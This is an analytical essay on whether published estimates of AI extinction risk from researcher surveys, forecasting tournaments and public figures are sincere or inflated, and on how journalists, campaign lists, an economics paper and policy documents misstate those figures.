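At the end of the tournament, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the groups were furthest apart on AI and that few people had changed their minds.

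Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, noticed that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not especially extreme short-range ones. These participants also overestimated the long-range AI risk that other people would report. The paper suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when feedback was less likely to embarrass them.

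Suppose a researcher starts out believing that the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 15%. When she forecasts a test score for 2024, she looks for reasons she might be wrong because she knows someone will check. For the 2100 forecast, she reads five more arguments for catastrophe and none against, and comes to believe 30%. The 30% she reports is biased but sincere, so it isn't a strategic report.

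However, a liar who wanted the prizes would show the same contrast between short and long range as her, answering honestly about 2024 and exaggerating about 2100. The contrast could also reflect sincere disagreement. A commenter under the institute's announcement noted that the people most and least concerned about AI had largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. Someone can sincerely expect little harm by 2030 and a great deal later, once much more powerful systems exist.

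### What the worried participants expected others to say

The second finding is more informative because the institute could score predictions of other people's forecasts within months. As with the Bayesian truth serum, those predictions should reflect what people really believe.

Suppose the typical participant will report 3%. Someone who sincerely believes 20% may predict that others will say 8%. Someone who believes 3% but reports 20% to alarm people has no reason to expect 8%, and predicting it would reduce her chance of a bonus. We would therefore expect people who really hold high estimates to overestimate what others report.

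An exaggerator might also overstate her prediction to make concern about AI look more common, or she might expect other people to exaggerate too. The finding is about a group, which could include a few liars among many sincere people. Still, the finding favours sincerity over strategic reporting as an explanation of most of the high forecasts.

Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks. Someone who wanted attention for AI alone would gain nothing by inflating the other two, so a general readiness to take extreme dangers seriously explains the pattern better. However, someone who wanted to promote work on all extinction risks could have inflated all three.

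The institute also found that the people who predicted others' views best gave lower estimates for every source of catastrophe. This is weaker evidence for the low estimates than it may appear, because everyone may lean on their own view when guessing what others will say. If so, those nearest the typical answer will guess best, and the typical answer here was low.

Selection bias probably explains part of the gap between specialists and superforecasters. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, a recruitment notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked interested people to answer questions about their views on existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. The commenter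 who cited the dropout figures suspected that the remaining experts were unusually open to strange ideas. That's a guess, but experts who volunteer to spend four months debating existential risk are unlikely to be typical of their profession.

Participants who commented on the announcement gave reasons for the failure to persuade other than distrust of the other side's numbers. Replies often took more than a week, by which time one participant had forgotten his own reasoning, and many of the written arguments were hasty. Another wished he could have discussed the disagreements on a call. One suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn, which could affect sincere opinions as easily as false ones.

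### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated progress in AI. The first four rows of this table give the average probability that each group assigned to what happened, and the last two compare median forecasts with the outcome.

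| Question | Superforecasters | Specialists | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI performance on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% | Occurred |
| AI performance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% | Occurred |
| AI performance on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% | Occurred |
| AI gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | Occurred in July 2025 |
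| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

Lying on these questions would have hurt people's chances of winning a prize, so the errors were probably sincere. In each row, the specialists expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. People who spend their careers on a technology may expect a lot from it. The superforecasters gave very low probabilities to striking developments in AI even when accuracy could win them a prize. Both tendencies could carry over to forecasts of extinction without anyone deliberately inflating or deflating an answer.

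The institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the long-run risks. If either the high or the low estimates had come mainly from careless forecasters, those people should have done worse on the scored questions. The result is weak evidence about honesty, because someone could do well on questions that pay for accuracy and still deliberately misstate their estimates for 2100.

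It isn't a strong test of competence either. Even with all 169 participants, chance would often produce a correlation of 0.1 in either direction. Accuracy on 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill, especially because many concerned unlikely events that didn't occur or quantities that barely changed. A rule that always predicted no change beat the individual forecasters.

More questions will close in 2030 and might help distinguish the explanations. If worried participants were honest only where the institute paid for accuracy, their forecasts should become abruptly more extreme between 2030, the last date with a prize, and the first date without one. If they gradually relaxed their standards as feedback became more distant, the change should be smoother. The comparison would have to account for later deadlines giving any catastrophe more time to happen.

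### The dispute over who answers ESPAI

The best-known complaint about ESPAI is that it makes researchers look more alarmed than they are. Critics quoted by Scientific American blamed the questions, the survey's funding and the choice of respondents, but none accused the respondents of lying.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He said many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and objected that some required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Others pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders associated with effective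 altruism.

Dietterich's objection to the assumption about future machines applies to the question on long-run impact, but not to the general extinction wording, which had the higher mean, so the assumption can't have made the extinction figure high. Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer, but the loss-of-control wording did name a mechanism and received higher answers than the general wording.

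A sceptic who wanted to lower the published figure could have entered 0% and collected about $50. Dietterich refused to take part, and so gave up his influence on the result.

AI Impacts replied to such criticisms in October 2025. It argued that a 15% response rate was normal or good for a survey of this size, citing an analysis of 199 surveys that would predict about 10% for invitation lists of more than 20,000 people. It also pointed out that people could see only the vague invitation and three pages before they had to answer something, and that only the third page mentioned extinction. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, so few people can have quit because of the main extinction question, which came last.

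The remaining 492 people looked at the first pages and answered nothing. In the worst case, all of them left because they believed the chance of catastrophe was 0%. Adding them back as 0% answers would make the 41st percentile of the published answers the new median, which would be just enough to bring the median for the long-run question below 5%. The mean for the general extinction wording would fall from 16.2% to 13.8% if these people had been spread evenly across the three wordings. This worst case is very unlikely, since many people close a survey because they are busy.

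Others may have declined the survey without opening it. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that about 10% of non-respondents did not take part for reasons related to their opinions. If they all believed 0% and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the true median would be about the 45th percentile of the published answers. That is still 5%, so AI Impacts is right that a boycott of this size would hardly matter. Under the same assumptions, the mean would be 14.8%.

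The share could be higher, since two of the 12 people who explained why they refused the 2024 survey cited its expected consequences. With only 12 answers, the true proportion citing consequences among people willing to explain their refusal could be anywhere from 2% to almost half, and those people may differ from the others who refused.

If the people who refused to take part believe the risk is small, their absence raises the estimates they dislike. Enthusiasm for the survey in the AI safety community probably raises them too. AI Impacts says a handful of people wrote to check that safety-minded colleagues had received an invitation.

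Differences in who responds can lower the result as well as raise it. People who did their undergraduate studies in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and those who responded gave a higher median probability of extinction or disempowerment. Women were 66% as likely to respond and generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad.

### The respondents who had hardly thought about it

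AI Impacts' strongest check is that respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines gave a median answer of 5%. These respondents had at most talked about the subject a few times.

The overall median is still 5% when every committed respondent is removed, so committed campaigners did not produce that figure by turning up in large numbers or by inflating their answers. They could have done so only if many of them had also lied about how much they had thought about AI, which seems far-fetched.

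It doesn't show that people had carefully considered the 5% figure. Someone who has barely thought about a question may choose a number that sounds small but responsible, and the public's answers changed enormously when Karger's team altered the format. Dietterich doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, and he is surely right about this group, though people can answer hastily and still be honest.

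The check doesn't show how much the most interested tenth of respondents raised the mean, which depends on how high their answers were. If the other 90% averaged 12%, the interested tenth must have averaged 53% to produce the overall mean of 16.2%. If the others averaged 15%, the interested tenth must have averaged only 27%. Either is compatible with a median of 5% in every group. Anyone with the published data could calculate the actual averages, but a high average among the most interested respondents could still be sincere.

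### Groups that choose themselves

Two surveys from early 2026 show how high honest answers might go among people who are already worried.

In February, the organisers of an invitation-only meeting on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The published results cover 59 people, described as leaders and key thinkers in AI safety and related fields, who agreed to share their answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the second survey, a Harvard survey that Greg Kestin and Nate Soares ran in March at an event about Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

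| Group | Answers | Wording | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (ESPAI 2023) | 1,321 | AI is the cause, no deadline | 5% | 16.2% |
| Safety leaders | 59 | Any cause, before 2100 | 25% | 34.1% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | 89 | AI is the cause, no deadline, companies largely unimpeded | 40–60% bracket | 50.5% |

The lowest answer any safety leader gave was 5%, the same as the median researcher's. Half of the leaders answered between 14% and 50%. If their honest median were as low as 5%, at least a quarter of them must have believed 5% or less but reported 14% or more. Selection explains their high answers much more easily, because people who think the danger is negligible seldom become leaders in preventing it. The organisers acknowledged that the group was self-selected. One critic added that the organisers had chosen invitees partly for their views and given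 them memos to read, some of which argued for particular priorities.

These leaders might still have a financial reason to exaggerate, as many depend on donors who want to reduce the risk. The same survey partly tests this, because respondents also said where the field should spend more. On average, they leaned slightly towards spending less on the danger that AI systems themselves seize control, and only 15% picked technical safety research as one of the areas that most needed extra money. People inflating the risk to attract money for that work would be unlikely to give these answers. But advocacy and government policy were among their top choices, so the result doesn't rule out exaggeration meant to influence legislators.

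Suppose the most interested tenth of ESPAI respondents had answered like the safety leaders, with a mean of 34%. Removing them would lower the overall mean only from 16.2% to 14.1%, so something else would have to account for most of the gap between the mean and the median. The simplest explanation would be that some researchers outside the safety community also give high numbers.

The Harvard audience gave even higher estimates than the leaders, although only ten of the 89 called themselves experts on the subject. They had come to hear an author whose book title states the conclusion. Kestin and Soares asked them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference, which probably raised their answers. Before the event, people's answers did not differ significantly by how familiar they already were with the arguments.

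After a talk and discussion lasting about an hour, the mean had risen to 56.9%, and 35 of the 89 people had changed their answers. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60% moved to a higher bracket and none moved down. Of the ten experts, two moved down and none moved up. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, but the poll was anonymous and confidence rose along with the estimates, so many probably did change their minds.

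### Familiarity with the arguments

That result fits a rival explanation of why estimates are so far apart, which is that many sceptics don't know the safety literature. Field (2025) suggests this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, after surveying 111 people with training or experience in AI. He asked how far they agreed with statements such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", but didn't ask for probabilities.

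About 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the tendency of AI systems with very different goals to pursue some of the same things, such as their own survival. People who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated. Similarly, 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than humans) thought people could always switch off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

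If Field is right, a safety researcher who says 40% and a colleague who says 1% may both be honest but have read different things. His evidence supports only a small effect, though. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the "overstated" claim was 0.23, or about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Worry about AI could also lead people to read about its dangers, rather than the reverse.

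In Field's survey, agreement that the risks were overstated averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale among safety researchers, far below the 3.27 among academics. But every average he gives for the safety researchers is a multiple of one seventh, so these figures probably come from seven people. Most of the safety researchers had also taken part in the fellowship that funded the survey, which makes selection bias a serious problem.

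He also randomly assigned each participant one of four short passages to read. Three were about the dangers of advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't discuss catastrophe. The passages didn't clearly change people's beliefs, but with 87 people remaining after the reading, about 22 per passage, he could have detected only a large effect. The Harvard newcomers' beliefs shifted more, but they had chosen to spend an evening on the topic.

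### A survey that asked about worries

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London argue that ESPAI hides the diversity and uncertainty of researchers' views by asking for probabilities. In June and July 2024, they instead asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

Only 3.4% of the 3,718 responses mentioned existential risk, while 10.6% mentioned malicious use, 8.8% misinformation and 7.1% jobs. In a separate question, 87% of researchers said the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks.

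These answers are consistent with a median of 5% for extinction. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. Related worries also appeared under other headings, such as alignment and control (4.0%) and advanced AI (2.0%). But the survey makes it harder to believe that most AI researchers are preoccupied with catastrophe, and it fits the idea that many ESPAI respondents gave a number they rarely think about.

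The survey also gives a rough idea of how many people might want to inflate an estimate. The share would be 3.4% if only those who named this danger first had a strong wish to do so. If the same share of ESPAI respondents had all reported 90% while believing 10%, they would have raised the ESPAI mean by 2.7 points. Even this generous allowance for lying leaves most of the 11-point gap between the mean and the median unexplained.

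A slightly larger group, 5.1%, worried most about hype. Some of them may want the public to hear lower numbers, but false answers from so few people could lower the mean only slightly.

The sample has problems of its own. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to an online repository, and paid none of them. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. About 5% of those invited finished it, compared with 14% for ESPAI in 2023, and the analysis includes only 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number invited. O'Donovan and colleagues assume that some self-selection occurred. With so many people missing, their survey can't be used to settle whether ESPAI has too many worried respondents, especially as they asked a different question.

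They also found that researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI. Company researchers may say this out of self-interest, because they sincerely trust systems they know well, or because people who already held this view were more willing to work at a company. A one-time anonymous survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

### The missing comparison

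No published study appears to have compared the same people's public and anonymous answers about AI catastrophe.

Public estimates are a poor substitute. Field contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who has put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. None of the 59 safety leaders went above 95%, but Yampolskiy is famous partly because his estimate is so high, and nobody has shown that he would give a different one in private.

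Two existing datasets could provide more evidence on this question. The organisers of the safety leaders' survey could say whether people who refused to share their answers gave different numbers from the 59 who agreed. The tournament organisers could ask participants for permission to compare their forecasts, which many made under anonymous usernames, with anything they said publicly at the time. They would need to match the wording and dates closely, because more than a third of the Harvard audience changed their answers in a single evening while remaining anonymous throughout.

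## How headlines and policy documents pass on the distortion

Before a legislator reads about respondents' estimates, the survey team chooses a statistic to summarize them, a journalist shortens the description, and a campaign group, an economist or a government adviser may copy the shortened version. Any of them can change what the number means, even if they and the respondents are all honest.

### Three headlines from the same answers

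Headlines about the 2023 ESPAI can correctly report that AI researchers put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 5% (the median) or 16% (the mean), or that between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question, gave it at least a 10% chance. False answers affect these three figures very differently.

Suppose that 5% of the people who answered the general wording, or about 66 of them, all misreported in the same way.

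| What the 66 people believed and said | Effect on the median | Effect on the mean | Effect on the share saying 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed 8%, said 10% | None | +0.1 points | +5 points |
| Believed 8%, said 90% | None | +4.1 points | +5 points |
| Believed 20%, said 90% | None | +3.5 points | None |
| Believed 10%, said 1% | −5 points | −0.45 points | −5 points |

The share of people reporting 10% or more depends on how many lie their way across that threshold, however small their lies are. In the first row, 66 people each add two percentage points to their reported probability, which raises the share by five percentage points but barely changes the mean. Someone who already believes the probability is 20% can't change the share by exaggerating.

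The last row shows that the median isn't always the safest choice. About 47% of respondents to the general wording said 10% or more, so if another 5% of respondents had believed 10% but said 1%, the median of honest answers would have been 10% instead of 5%.

The threshold is also easy to misquote. In one passage, Grace and colleagues write that 41% to 51% of respondents gave a "greater than 10%" chance, but their chart shows the share who said 10% *or higher*. The difference matters because many people answer exactly 10%. In the next round, 51% said 10% or more and 26% said 25% or more, so the share who said *more* than 10% could have been only about half of that 51%.

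Journalists usually shorten the result further. According to Scientific American, headlines in January 2024 were variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Half the respondents gave 5% or more, and the question also covered humanity's permanent disempowerment. AI Impacts warns that reducing the result to a "risk of extinction" can mislead, partly because some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments.

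News articles can include these details. Portfolio gave the mean, the median and the 10% response rate for the latest round. It also explained that the question covered more than extinction and that the answers were expert guesses about an unprecedented risk.

### What "10%" refers to

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. That same week, his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. The summary above the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) attributes Hubinger's estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and changes the period to "this decade".

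One person's estimate became a group's, and the period shrank from ten years to about four. A 10% risk over four years is more than twice as high per year as a 10% risk over ten. The summary's writer probably combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's date.

In an article that Insider.gr republished in Greek, Bloomberg's journalists asked whether AI will kill us all. To answer this, they used the Forecasting Research Institute's question about a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population.

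The word "catastrophic" can cover much smaller events too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual. The examples of a catastrophic outcome were over a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses, and a single severe hurricane can cause losses that large.

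A reader could therefore see "10%" attached to at least four different claims.

| Source of the figure | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, fourth round (median) | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None |
| Evan Hubinger (more than 10%) | Extinction | About 2036 |
| LEAP (median expert, if AI progress is rapid) | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2100 |
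| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (more than 10% for each of 18 risks) | For example, over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2030 |

These figures don't support one another, although a headline writer could easily present them as though they did.

### Lists of public figures

Many readers see these probabilities in lists of estimates from well-known people. The campaign group PauseAI publishes a *List of p(doom) values*, using informal shorthand for the probability of a very bad outcome from AI. The list includes 22 named individuals, along with survey results and comparisons such as Russian roulette. PauseAI acknowledges that people define p(doom) differently and often give no time span.

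A list like this contains the kind of statement most exposed to persuasion motives, since each speaker chooses the whole figure and wants an audience. It also leaves out everyone who refuses to give a number. The entry for PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, has a note that the remaining 60% is largely "we can pause", so his estimate allows for the chance that his own campaign succeeds. The list also puts machine-learning researchers' mean answer next to superforecasters' median answer, though it gives the researchers' medians in a note.

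Speakers often attach conditions to their estimates that are easy to lose. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a reported estimate by Marcus Williams of OpenAI of a 70% risk of extinction within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If he thought such measures had an even chance of happening and would remove the danger, his overall estimate would be 35%. The same source gives an estimate of about 50%, with no time span, from Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researcher.

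Irving also appears in an interview series by the nonprofit Palisade Research. According to smartmania.cz, the series' makers found interviewees through their own contacts and acknowledge that safety team members are overrepresented. Another interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. Her colleague Neel Nanda put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

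Public estimates could also be too low. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which Coxon denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt. He said many executives and senior researchers soften their wording in the press to sound sensible, but that he hears the same people express fear. His account is first-hand, but he was trying to raise the alarm and gave none of their private estimates.

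A better list would give the event and deadline for every number, as AI Impacts does in its collection. That collection includes two estimates from 2020 by the philosopher Toby Ord. He gave a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120, and a 20% chance that humanity won't survive in control of its future if something more intelligent than us is created this century. A list without these details would have to leave out one estimate or make him seem to contradict himself.

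Some of the people on these lists dislike putting a number on the risk. The website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a note expressing concerns about assigning a "p(doom)", although Yudkowsky's estimate of over 95% is one of the highest on PauseAI's list.

### From a campaign list to an economics paper

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, show how such a list can enter academic work. In this paper, first posted in 2025, the two economists ask how much extinction risk a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would accept in exchange for much faster growth. They break the path to doom into four probabilities:

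- *p*₁ is the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives.
- *p*₂ is the chance that it then takes over the most important decisions.
- *p*₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human wellbeing when it does.
- *p*₄ is the chance that its goals are good at first but it can't correct them later.

The overall probability of doom is *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

Growiec and Prettner know of no survey that asked experts for the four parts, so they made up values that roughly reproduce estimates on PauseAI's list. For Geoffrey Hinton they use 0.7, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6, which give 48%, close to the list's 50%. They state clearly that the values are their own illustrations.

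Hinton's 50% had already changed meaning by then. PauseAI's note on his entry cites a remark that good outcomes for humanity were "Kinda 50-50", and adds that he had earlier said 10%. The other 50% could include disappointing futures in which people are still alive and in charge, but the paper treats it as the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment.

Growiec and Prettner also add a time span that PauseAI's list doesn't give. Citing their table, they write that experts have repeatedly given estimates above 10% "for the next 25-75 years". They describe Ord's total estimate of one in six as the chance of extinction by 2100, although he estimated the chance of existential catastrophe, a broader category, over the next hundred years.

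These errors don't affect the paper's best-known result, that the planner should accept AI takeover only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28%. Growiec and Prettner get that figure by assuming that the economy grows 30% a year after takeover, that the planner discounts the future by 3% a year, and that the coefficient of risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is 1.5. If the coefficient were 1, the planner would accept a risk of 45%.

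With the coefficient at 1.5, exaggeration by the people named in the paper's table would hardly matter. Even if they had all inflated their estimates tenfold, the corrected estimates would still be above the 0.28% limit, except Yann LeCun's, which is below it even without correction. Exaggeration could matter a great deal with the coefficient at 1, since Hinton's 50% is above the 45% limit and his earlier 10% is far below it. The comparison is rough because the limits apply once AI has taken over, while the public estimates also allow for the chance that it never does.

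The paper's second conclusion, that the world spends far too little on AI safety, relies more on the list. Growiec and Prettner write that even with LeCun's low estimate, the planner would pay at least 10% of all consumption every year to remove the risk. The list puts his estimate below 0.01%. To match it, they set the chance of takeover at only 0.5%, and *p*₃ and *p*₄ at 1% each. But they calculate the payment as if takeover had already happened. The risk is then about 2%, or 200 times the estimate they attribute to him.

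Putting the 0.5% chance of takeover back into the calculation cuts the payment from 25% of consumption to about 0.14%, with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate. That would still be tens of billions of dollars a year worldwide, compared with the $50 million that Growiec and Prettner cite for spending on catastrophic AI risks in 2020. So their conclusion probably still holds, as long as the money would remove the risk, as their calculation assumes.

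At one point the paper gives the 0.28% limit as 0.0028%. This is its largest error, and it has nothing to do with anyone's motives. A reader who quoted the wrong figure would understate the limit by a factor of 100, more than most exaggerators would overstate a probability.

### A vote share reported as a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute, which is more careful with wording than most organisations, made a similar mistake when it published the first LEAP results in 2025. Its summary gave the average expert's probability of rapid AI progress by 2030 as 23%.

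The survey had actually asked panelists to predict what percentage of the LEAP panel would say, at the end of 2030, that the rapid scenario was the closest match to reality. The 23% was therefore a predicted share of votes.

Suppose Ana is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario in 2030. Ben thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both expect an average vote share of 23%, but Ben gives the rapid scenario a 23% chance of winning and Ana gives it no chance. If Ben had reported the most likely share instead of the average, he would have answered 0%.

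Readers pointed out the problem online, and the institute changed its report to describe the figure as a share of panelists. None of the respondents had misreported anything.

A reader who wants one overall risk figure from LEAP might treat the 23% as the probability of rapid progress and multiply it by the median expert's 10% for that scenario, which would add 2.3 percentage points to the overall risk. On Ana's view, the right addition could be close to zero.

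### Figures in policy documents

Policy writers often want a number they can compare with other risks. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* converts forecasts of AI catastrophe into an annual risk so that readers can compare it with the risk of dam failure and with industrial safety limits. It credits the method to a 2026 Lancet Commission on global threats to health, which used answers from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

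The tournament's domain experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022, these estimates become about 0.04% and 0.005% a year. The arithmetic is correct, but the annual figures can make an opinion look like a measured failure rate.

An even yearly rate also implies that the danger is the same every year. In LEAP's rapid scenario, the median forecasts imply a yearly risk about twice as high before 2050 as after it. Globaia sensibly does not convert ESPAI's 10% to a yearly rate, because the question sets no date.

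*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review that covers ESPAI and LEAP, warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field and that small changes of wording can greatly change the answers. But in its discussion of wording, it pairs ESPAI's dates with the wrong definition, a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which comes from an earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom. ESPAI's dates were for machines that do *every* task better and more cheaply than people, so a policymaker who relied on the review would think researchers had given those dates for a much weaker technology.

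An adviser who wants a second opinion may now ask a chatbot. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models to ESPAI's general question. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers gave.

Developers train chatbots on large amounts of human writing, which probably includes the published estimates and arguments about them. Chatbots could therefore repeat any exaggeration in those sources, and their answers could seem neutral because a chatbot has no career to protect. If an adviser asked five chatbots and they all answered close to 10%, the agreement could look like independent confirmation even though the answers probably drew on the same sources.

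### Whether governments should use the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in a 2024 essay that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Forecasters have no past cases to count and no established theory like the one astronomers use to calculate an asteroid's path, so they have to rely on personal judgment. A forecaster's success with ordinary questions doesn't show that she can tell a 1% chance of extinction from a 10% one. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on contested guesses.

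AI Impacts answers this kind of objection by pointing out that policymakers can't avoid guessing. Whether a government rushes a technology or regulates it, it is betting on how large the benefits and harms will be. AI Impacts argues that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. It adds that the survey disproves the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

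The two positions overlap, because AI Impacts doesn't want governments to act on the exact numbers either. It recommends treating them as rough estimates and responding with more dedicated analysis. Thomas Dietterich, who refused to take the survey, also told Scientific American that useful answers would require funding for careful assessments of each risk and benefit.

Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger case against any policy that makes sense at 10% but not at 3%, since no survey can reliably distinguish the two. But some policies make sense across most of the range. Requiring companies to report serious AI incidents, for example, might be worthwhile whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 20%, and even at 0% because of smaller accidents.

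Strategic reporting probably adds little to the unreliability of large anonymous surveys at present. Even the previous section's generous allowance for lying would have raised the 2023 mean by only 2.7 points. A journalist who quotes the mean instead of the median raises the headline figure by 11 points without anyone lying. Misreports could matter more in lists of named people's estimates and in the share of respondents who give a probability of 10% or more.

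If governments started to rely on the surveys, respondents would have a stronger motive to misreport, though confusion about wording wouldn't get worse. If a legislature decided to restrict AI development whenever the median researcher put the risk at 10% or more, people on both sides would have a good reason to try to move the median. In the latest ESPAI, about 15 of the 1,489 respondents could have decided whether it reached that threshold.
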